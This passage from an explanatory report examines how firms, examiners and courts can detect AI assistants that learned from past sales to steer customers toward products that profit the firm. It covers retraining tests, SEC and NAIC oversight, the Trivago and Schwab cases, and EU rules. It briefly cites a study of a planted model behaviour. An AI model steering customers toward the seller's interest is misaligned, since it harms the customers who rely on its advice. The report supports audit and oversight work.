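Chance differences between training runs matter more. Nautiyal trained a model three times, changing only the random seed, and the planted behaviour appeared in 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. The retailer should therefore train perhaps five copies on each set of records. If copies trained on the same records typically vary by 4 points, the difference between two averages is uncertain by about 6 points either way. The 22-point effect is well above that margin, and the 7-point effect is only just above it. The 51% average could be from 46% to 56%, so a small preference for H may remain.

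Random display also costs money. The shop earns an average of $25.60 per router from its usual mix of sales and $19 from an even mix. Collecting about 1,300 sales, as many as in the original records, would take 10,000 visitors and cost roughly $8,600 in profit. Customers lose nothing here because the routers are equally good, but random display across a whole catalogue would show people many products they don't want. *Debias Can be Unreliable* (2024) notes that data from random display are scarce because collecting them is expensive and can severely damage a platform's revenue.

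A shop can limit the cost by randomising only between close substitutes, or for a small share of visitors. A small random sample may be too small to train on alone, but *Bounding System-Induced Biases in Recommender Systems with A Randomized Dataset* (Liu et al., 2023) describes methods that use one to guide training on the ordinary records. Some alternate between training on the random sample and the ordinary records, and others train a model on each and keep the two models consistent.

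### Small copies and rented models

Training five copies on each of three sets of records takes 15 runs, which may be too expensive for a large model even if the retailer repeats only its own fine-tuning. The retailer could train smaller or cheaper copies instead, but they may not learn the same preference. Rosser and Lee cut down OLMo's fine-tuning by using 1% of the data and training only a small add-on to the model. About 49% of the resulting model's responses counted as usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the published model.

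The retailer should therefore check that a small copy trained on the original records also recommends H about 80% of the time. If the copy recommends H only 60% of the time, a fall to 55% after the correction is weak evidence about the full assistant. A copy that reaches 80% could still be relying on a different proxy, such as warranty instead of brand, so the retailer should run the product swap on both the copy and the full assistant.

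A firm that rents a model and fine-tunes it through the supplier's service can audit its own records, compare answers before and after its fine-tuning, and retrain that stage, but it can't examine the supplier's earlier training. A firm that licenses a finished shopping assistant can't see any of the training data and, on its own, can only compare the assistant's answers before and after each update. It could ask the supplier to run the retraining tests, ideally as a condition of the contract, though a supplier that earns a commission on sales would have a financial reason not to find a problem. Open models are a poor substitute because few developers publish both their training data and a checkpoint from each stage. Blank and colleagues had to limit their analysis to the OLMo and Tulu families for that reason.

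## How regulators and courts examine a firm's model

A retailer may never check its assistant for a preference for H, and it can keep the finding to itself if it discovers one. Regulators and courts can demand records that a firm would rather not share, and regulators can sometimes require the firm to run tests. The most useful examples come from investment advice, insurance and hotel booking.

### The SEC's proposal for investment firms

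In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed the most detailed official procedure so far for checking whether a firm's software takes the firm's own interests into account. The proposal applied to brokers and investment advisers, who often have a reason to steer clients. For example, a fund company may share revenue with a broker that sells its funds, and a firm that offers two types of account may earn more from one of them.

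The rules would have covered any model, algorithm or similar method that predicts or guides investment behaviour when a firm deals with investors. This definition was broad enough to include a rented language model and a spreadsheet that recommends a mix of assets. The rules would not have covered tools that only inform people or handle routine tasks, such as a page showing an account balance or a chatbot that resets passwords.

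A firm would have had to take three steps:

1. Evaluate each use of the technology, including uses it could reasonably foresee, and identify any conflict of interest. The firm would test the technology before first using it, after any material change, and periodically after that.
2. Determine whether the conflict puts the firm's interest ahead of the investor's.
3. Eliminate any conflict that does, or neutralise its effect.

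Under the proposal, a conflict existed whenever the technology considered an interest of the firm. A lawyer could argue that the router assistant doesn't do this, because it never sees a margin. The SEC partly addressed that argument by telling firms to look for proxies for their interests as well as for revenue itself. It also said that testing might reveal old business practices that a model had copied from historical data. For example, a model might have been trained on the records of a broker whose staff had long promoted the funds that paid it most.

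The firm also did not have to intend the result. The SEC described an algorithm that uses outdated, higher costs for other companies' products but current, lower costs for the firm's identical products. Suppose the firm's fund and a rival's both charge 0.10% a year, but the database still lists the rival's fee as 0.20%. On a $10,000 investment, the model calculates a $10 annual saving that doesn't exist and recommends the firm's fund. Correcting the database would fix that error at once, but a preference learned from old sales would remain in the model's weights.

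The SEC listed an alternative that would have made its proposal less effective against learned steering in particular. Technologies that draw on large datasets would have been exempt from identification, evaluation and testing if the firm had no reason to believe that the data favoured its own interests. The router shop could have claimed this exemption in good faith, since its engineers had never seen a margin figure.

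Under the SEC's proposal, a firm that could not tell whether a model considered the firm's interests could not have completed the first step. It would have had to make the model more explainable, restrict its use or stop using it. The firm could have chosen its own test, and a product swap would probably have given an examiner more information than the model's own explanations.

Firms would also have had to document how they evaluated each technology, which conflicts they found, how they decided whose interest came first, and how they dealt with the result. They would have had to review these documents at least once a year and keep them for the SEC's examiners.

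### Applying the three steps to a broker

Suppose a broker's assistant recommends funds. Funds A and B track the same index and charge investors the same fee, but Fund A's sponsor pays the broker $20 a year for every $10,000 invested, and Fund B's sponsor pays nothing. The broker trained the assistant on past purchases, many of them from years when staff promoted Fund A. The training data don't include the payments.

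The broker's engineers first read the code and find no revenue figure. They then check for proxies for payment. The broker offers 200 funds, and 60 of them pay it. Five sponsors supply 54 of the paying funds and 6 of the others. Guessing that every fund from those five sponsors pays, and that no other fund does, is right for 188 of the 200 funds, so the sponsor's name is a strong proxy. When the engineers swap the sponsors' names on the listings for A and B, the share of recommendations for A's listing falls from 75% to 25%.

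The second step is harder because examiners may judge the same facts differently. If 100 customers each invest $10,000 on the assistant's advice, 25 more of them choose Fund A than would under an even split, which earns the broker an extra $500 a year and leaves the customers no worse off. One examiner might decide that the broker has put itself first, because its gain determined the advice, while another might say that nobody's interest suffered.

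A different pair of funds could show whether the assistant favours the broker. Suppose Fund C charges 0.30% and pays the broker, while the otherwise identical Fund D charges 0.10% and pays the broker nothing. The assistant recommends C in 60% of answers, although each customer who follows the advice pays an extra $20 a year. When the more expensive fund in a similar pair does not pay the broker, the assistant recommends it in 20% of answers. Ordinary mistakes therefore explain about 20 of the 60 percentage points, and the other 40 are advice that favours the broker at the customer's expense.

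In the third step, the broker can either eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. Refusing the sponsors' payments would eliminate the conflict, but the assistant would still recommend C and customers would still overpay. To neutralise the effect, the broker has to change what the assistant does, for example by retraining it on records corrected for exposure and then repeating the swap. Hiding the sponsors' names would work only if nothing else in the listings identified the funds whose sponsors pay.

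### Objections and withdrawal

Critics objected to the definition of a conflict, which covered any interest of the firm that the technology factored in to any degree. Almost every commercial system reflects the firm's interests in some way, if only by recommending products that the firm sells. The SEC addressed this in the second step, which would have required a firm to fix only the conflicts that put its interest first. The firm would still have had to evaluate the harmless ones, so critics also objected to the cost. The SEC expected simple tools to need only simple checks, but a firm with hundreds of spreadsheets would have had to find and document them all.

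Testing an assistant for learned steering with a few thousand requests costs little, but testing by repeatedly retraining a large model can be expensive. A rule could require the cheap test first, and retraining only if the result was suspicious. This would answer much of the objection for language models, though not for the spreadsheets.

Commissioner Hester Peirce, who voted against the proposal, was among those who accused it of bias against technology. The SEC called the rules technology-neutral because they did not favour one kind of software over another. But critics objected that the new duties would have applied to a program that pushed a high-paying fund and not to a broker who did the same over the telephone. The SEC treated software differently mainly because it can spread a conflict of interest to many investors very quickly.

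Part of this argument began two years earlier, when the SEC asked the public about the prompts and game-like features in investing apps and received more than 2,300 comments. Robinhood, which runs a trading app, argued that conflicts of interest are a normal part of finance and that investors can cope with them when firms disclose them properly. Other commenters wanted new rules. Pace University warned in its letter that such features can influence investors without their noticing.

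Robinhood's argument works best for conflicts the firm knows about. A broker that discloses a sponsor's payments still cannot disclose that its model has learned to favour that sponsor until somebody tests the model. A customer who reads about the payments would not learn whether they had affected the recommendation.

The SEC withdrew the proposal as of 17 June 2025, along with 13 others, and said that any future action would start with a new proposal. One of the 13 would have set minimum requirements for advisers that outsource certain services. Its withdrawal also matters for learned steering, because a firm that rents a model depends on the supplier for records of the model's earlier training.

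Advisers still owe their clients a fiduciary duty, and brokers must still act in the best interest of ordinary investors when making recommendations to them. Depending on the situation, firms must disclose, mitigate or eliminate their conflicts of interest. A model that steers customers toward worse funds could put a firm in breach of these duties. The withdrawn rules would also have required the firm to look for the problem, including any proxies, and to keep the evidence. Without those rules, an examiner may find that nobody tested the model for it.

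### What SEC examiners look for

SEC staff regularly examine the firms they regulate, but these examinations can easily focus on paperwork. In 2021, the staff reported that nearly all the advisers they had examined that gave advice electronically had received a deficiency letter. The most common faults were in compliance programmes, including policies, procedures and testing. An examiner who finds that a test is missing has found a real fault, but still does not know from that whether the model steers.

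The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026), a staff statement with no legal force, sets out the staff's plans for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. According to AltsWire's *SEC Division of Examinations Unveils 2026 Priorities*, examiners would review whether firms described their AI accurately and would pay close attention to conflicts of interest at advisers serving ordinary and retirement investors. These were the first priorities under SEC chairman Paul Atkins, who does not want examinations to be a "gotcha exercise", according to Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Releases 2026 Priorities* (2025).

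A check on accuracy could catch the broker in the example if it had advertised its assistant as impartial. The examiner could ask for evidence of impartiality, and the result of a product swap would contradict the claim. If the broker had said only that its assistant "uses AI to help you choose", the check would find nothing, because that statement is true. Reviewing whether each recommendation suited the customer would also miss steering between Funds A and B, because both suit anyone who wants that index.

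Examiners' attention to conflicts of interest is more promising. An examiner can ask for the payments on each fund during the training period and for the assistant's recommendation rates, then test whether the rates rise with the payments when fund quality is held fixed. The broker has both sets of figures, and nothing in the examiner's usual powers prevents the request. But an examiner who starts from the firm's list of known conflicts may not think to make it.

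### The insurance commissioners' questionnaire

States regulate insurance in the United States. Their regulators' national association, the NAIC (2026), has been developing a questionnaire for examining insurers' use of AI. Twelve states began testing it in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some included it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it to insurers separately. The trial was due to run through September.

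By August the association had renamed the AI Systems Evaluation Tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (NAIC, *Meeting Summary Report*, 2026). The supplement is optional and adds to the handbooks that examiners already use. Version 5.0, which the association prepared for public comment in September, has four parts, called exhibits.

| Exhibit | What the insurer reports |
|---|---|
| A | How many AI systems it uses in each part of the business, which kinds of model affect consumers or finances, and an inventory of models |
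| B | How it governs AI, including board oversight, risk assessment, complaints and suppliers |
| C | Details of high-risk models, including their purpose, limitations and testing |
| D | The types of data that went into developing a model, and where they came from |

For example, an insurer might have a website assistant that suggests home policies. Two of them have the same cover, price and claims record, but the insurer keeps the profit on its own policy and earns only a small commission on a partner's. The assistant has learned from past sales to favour the insurer's own policy.

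The insurer could complete every exhibit truthfully without revealing the steering. In Exhibit A, it would list one generative model that answers questions and suggests policies. In Exhibit B, it would cite a written programme, an annual board review and a system for tracking complaints. Few customers would complain, since the policy they bought was as good as the alternative.

The insurer might never have to report the assistant in Exhibit C, because insurers set their own criteria for high risk. The supplement defines inherent risk as the risk, before controls, of economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting, and learned steering causes the insurer no loss. The supplement also defines an adverse consumer outcome as one that violates standards the insurance department enforces, so a costly but lawful recommendation may not count. If regulators did ask for details, the insurer could report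 that the assistant had passed its tests for accuracy, unfair discrimination and declining performance.

Exhibit D comes closest to covering the data that could cause steering. It lists 24 types of data, from aerial imagery and driving behaviour to income and weather, and includes questions about how the model uses each one. The list doesn't include past sales, commission or profit margin. It suits its main purpose of finding personal or sensitive information that might lead to unfair treatment, and a record of which policy each customer bought looks harmless by comparison.

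Still, the supplement gives examiners a way to ask. They can adapt the exhibits, request a data dictionary and add further types of data on a 25th line. Four additions would be enough to start looking for learned steering:

| Where to add it | What to request | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibit A | Every model that suggests, ranks or describes policies, including for cross-selling | The insurer cannot leave the assistant out as a customer-service tool |
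| Exhibit C | Raw answers from a test that exchanges the brand and seller on equivalent policies | The examiner can see whether the labels change the advice |
| Exhibit D, line 25 | The sales used in training and a log of the policies each customer saw | The examiner can compare sales with exposure |
| A separate file | The insurer's profit or commission on each policy when it made those sales | The examiner can test whether the advice follows profit |

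The first request matters because the supplement defines direct consumer impact mainly in terms of eligibility, premiums and claims, and lists cross-selling only among its examples of marketing.

The kind of model also affects what an examiner can learn from the answers. Version 5.0 counts generalized linear models separately. Insurers commonly use these statistical formulas for pricing, and each feature in them has a visible coefficient. If one is used to rank policies, an examiner can read the coefficient for the insurer's own brand and ask what justifies it. For a language model, the examiner needs test results instead.

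### Written policies and working controls

In August, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a company that rates insurers' financial strength, gave the NAIC's working group a related warning. Imsirovic said that two insurers can have the same policy on AI but very different controls in practice, and that a monitoring dashboard that never leads to change is weak evidence. Imsirovic suggested asking for examples in which a person had challenged a model's result, changed it or stopped the process.

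In Imsirovic's experience, insurers asked about governance most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. That is weak protection against learned steering, because an employee who reviews the assistant's suggestions one at a time is no better placed than a single customer to notice the pattern. A useful reviewer would see monthly totals and the results of a label swap, and would have the authority to withdraw the model.

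Imsirovic also recommended that insurers retest a system when a supplier updates it. Exhibit C requests the date of the last test. An examiner who receives only that date should compare it with the date of the last update.

In December 2025, trade associations also heavily criticised the plan to trial the questionnaire, as Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. In a letter included in the NAIC's *Combined Comments* (2025), the American Council of Life Insurers said it wanted a targeted, streamlined tool that focused on outcomes, avoided needless complexity and protected confidential information.

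Examinations for learned steering would improve if they focused on outcomes. The checklist version of Exhibit B has 16 items about an insurer's processes, and the insurer in the example could complete all of them without anyone examining what the assistant recommends. One well-designed swap on 400 requests would take less of the insurer's time and give the regulator more information. Confidentiality is a fair concern because commission rates are commercially sensitive, but examiners already handle such figures, and the supplement includes an instruction to cite the laws that protect the information.

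The working group planned two rounds of public comment, followed by consideration of a final version at the association's November 2026 meeting in Dallas. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* describes the association's expansion of the trial, and version 5.0 added guidance on machine learning models.

States can also act separately. California, one of the twelve, is surveying insurers on how they use and govern AI and what part outside suppliers play. According to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026), responses are due on 30 December, and a public workshop on 15 December will cover fairness, transparency and insurers' responsibility for suppliers' technology. The department will use the results to decide whether consumers need further safeguards. The survey is therefore a chance to add questions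 about sales data, though the department cannot check the answers through a survey alone.

### Trivago's hotel rankings

A court case can go further than a questionnaire, because each side can have experts examine the system and challenge the other's analysis. Australia's consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, sued Trivago, a website that compares hotel prices. Trivago advertised itself as a way to find a cheap room. For each hotel, it displayed one booking site's offer most prominently, and booking sites paid it a fee whenever a user clicked on their offers.

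Experts analysed how those fees affected the ranking. In 2020, the Federal Court of Australia found that Trivago had misled consumers, because its algorithm gave significant weight to the fee and often did not highlight the cheapest offer. Trivago's own data showed that a more expensive offer took the top position over a cheaper one in 66.8% of listings. Trivago lost its appeal later that year, and in 2022 the court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million in penalties.

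The 66.8% figure was strong evidence against a promise of cheap rooms, but it does not measure how much of the problem the fees caused. A more expensive offer might rank first because it includes breakfast or free cancellation. An expert with access to the algorithm could isolate the effect of the fees by setting them all to the same value and running the ranking again. If the number of listings with a more expensive offer on top then fell from 668 to 300 in a sample of 1,000, the fees would account for 368 of those listings and other factors for the remaining 300.

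This test works only if the algorithm uses fees as an input. Suppose Trivago had trained a new model only on past clicks, and users had clicked most on the offers the old algorithm ranked highest. The new model could keep favouring the booking sites that used to pay the highest fees, and setting today's fees to zero would not change its rankings. The court would need the old rankings, the fees at the time and preferably a copy of the model retrained on corrected clicks.

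The legal result might have been the same if a model had learned to highlight expensive rooms. Australian law does not require proof that a company meant to mislead anyone, so a promise to help people find the cheapest room would still be false. The regulator could have proved its main point from prices and positions, without explaining what caused the ranking. That the preference was learned would matter more for the remedy, since an order to remove fees from the formula would accomplish nothing.

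The router shop would be harder to sue on this basis. H and L cost the same, so a preference for H breaks no promise about price. A regulator would need some other statement that the preference made false, such as that the assistant is impartial or recommends only on merit.

### Schwab's cash allocations

The second case concerns a robo-adviser, a service that builds and manages investment portfolios automatically. In June 2022, three Charles Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges that they had misled the service's clients about why its portfolios held so much cash. The companies neither admitted nor denied the findings.

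Schwab advertised the portfolios as having no advisory fee and described its method of building them as disciplined. The SEC later said that Schwab had set the share of cash in advance, at levels that guaranteed an affiliate a certain amount of revenue. Schwab's bank could lend the cash out at a higher rate than it paid clients. Holding more cash could reduce clients' returns when markets rose.

This can replace a fee. Suppose a client has $100,000 and the portfolio keeps 10% of it in cash. If the bank pays 0.5% on that $10,000 and lends it out at 3%, it earns $250 a year before costs. The client sees no charge, but the bank earns as much as it would from an annual fee of 0.25% on the whole portfolio.

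People had set the cash levels, so investigators could look for the decision, the revenue it was meant to produce and what the firm told clients. The automation mattered little, except that it applied the decision to every account. Investigators would have found the fixed percentage in the portfolio rules, and could learn the reason for it from the firm's internal documents.

If a model had learned the steering from past data, investigators would find no decision behind it. Suppose another adviser trained a model on portfolios that its staff had built when the firm wanted clients to hold more cash. The model now keeps 10% in cash, although nobody chose that figure and the firm dropped that policy long ago. An investigator could compare its portfolios with those of an adviser that earns nothing from cash, for clients with the same goals and tolerance for risk. If the other adviser kept 3%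 in cash, the 7-point difference would need an explanation. The investigator could then have the model retrained on portfolios from before the policy, to see whether the portfolios built under it had caused the difference.

Whether the firm knew or should have known about the steering would also become a central issue. Investment advisers in the United States can breach their duties through negligence, so a lack of intent is not a complete defence. A warning from an engineer or an unexplained rise in cash revenue would count against the firm. Without such signs, the firm could argue that nothing had prompted it to test, and the SEC could no longer reply that a rule required the test anyway.

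### European rules on ranking and data

European Union consumer law addresses rankings more directly. It requires online marketplaces and comparison sites to disclose paid placement and to tell users the main parameters that determine the order of search results and how important each one is. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, adds a similar duty to explain recommender systems in plain language.

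A firm whose model learned to steer customers could comply with a disclosure rule without revealing the steering. The router shop could truthfully state that its ranking depends on relevance, price, ratings and past purchases. The preference for H came from past purchases, but a customer could not tell that from the list. This kind of disclosure works for a sponsored position or a profit term in a formula because the firm knows it is there.

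The Digital Markets Act goes beyond disclosure. It forbids the largest platforms, which the European Commission designates as gatekeepers, to rank their own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. The ban concerns how a gatekeeper treats the products, so a preference that a model learned by itself could breach it. However, the ban covers only favouring the gatekeeper's own offers over other companies' offers. If a gatekeeper sold both H and L itself and earned more on H, steering customers from L to H would fall outside it.

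The European rules most useful for detecting learned steering are those on access to platforms' algorithms and data. Under the Digital Services Act, regulators can require very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms, including recommender systems. Since October 2025, researchers approved by national authorities can also apply for those platforms' unpublished data. Their work must concern systemic risks in the EU, which under the act include harm to consumer protection.

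An application could therefore ask for logs of which products a platform displayed, the purchases that followed and the results of the platform's own ranking tests, which outside researchers normally lack. Platforms can object that a request would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, and they would probably object to sharing profit margins. A researcher could ask for the products sorted into five bands by margin instead of exact figures. The bands would be enough to check whether the platform recommends higher-margin products more often, and they would reveal much less about the business.
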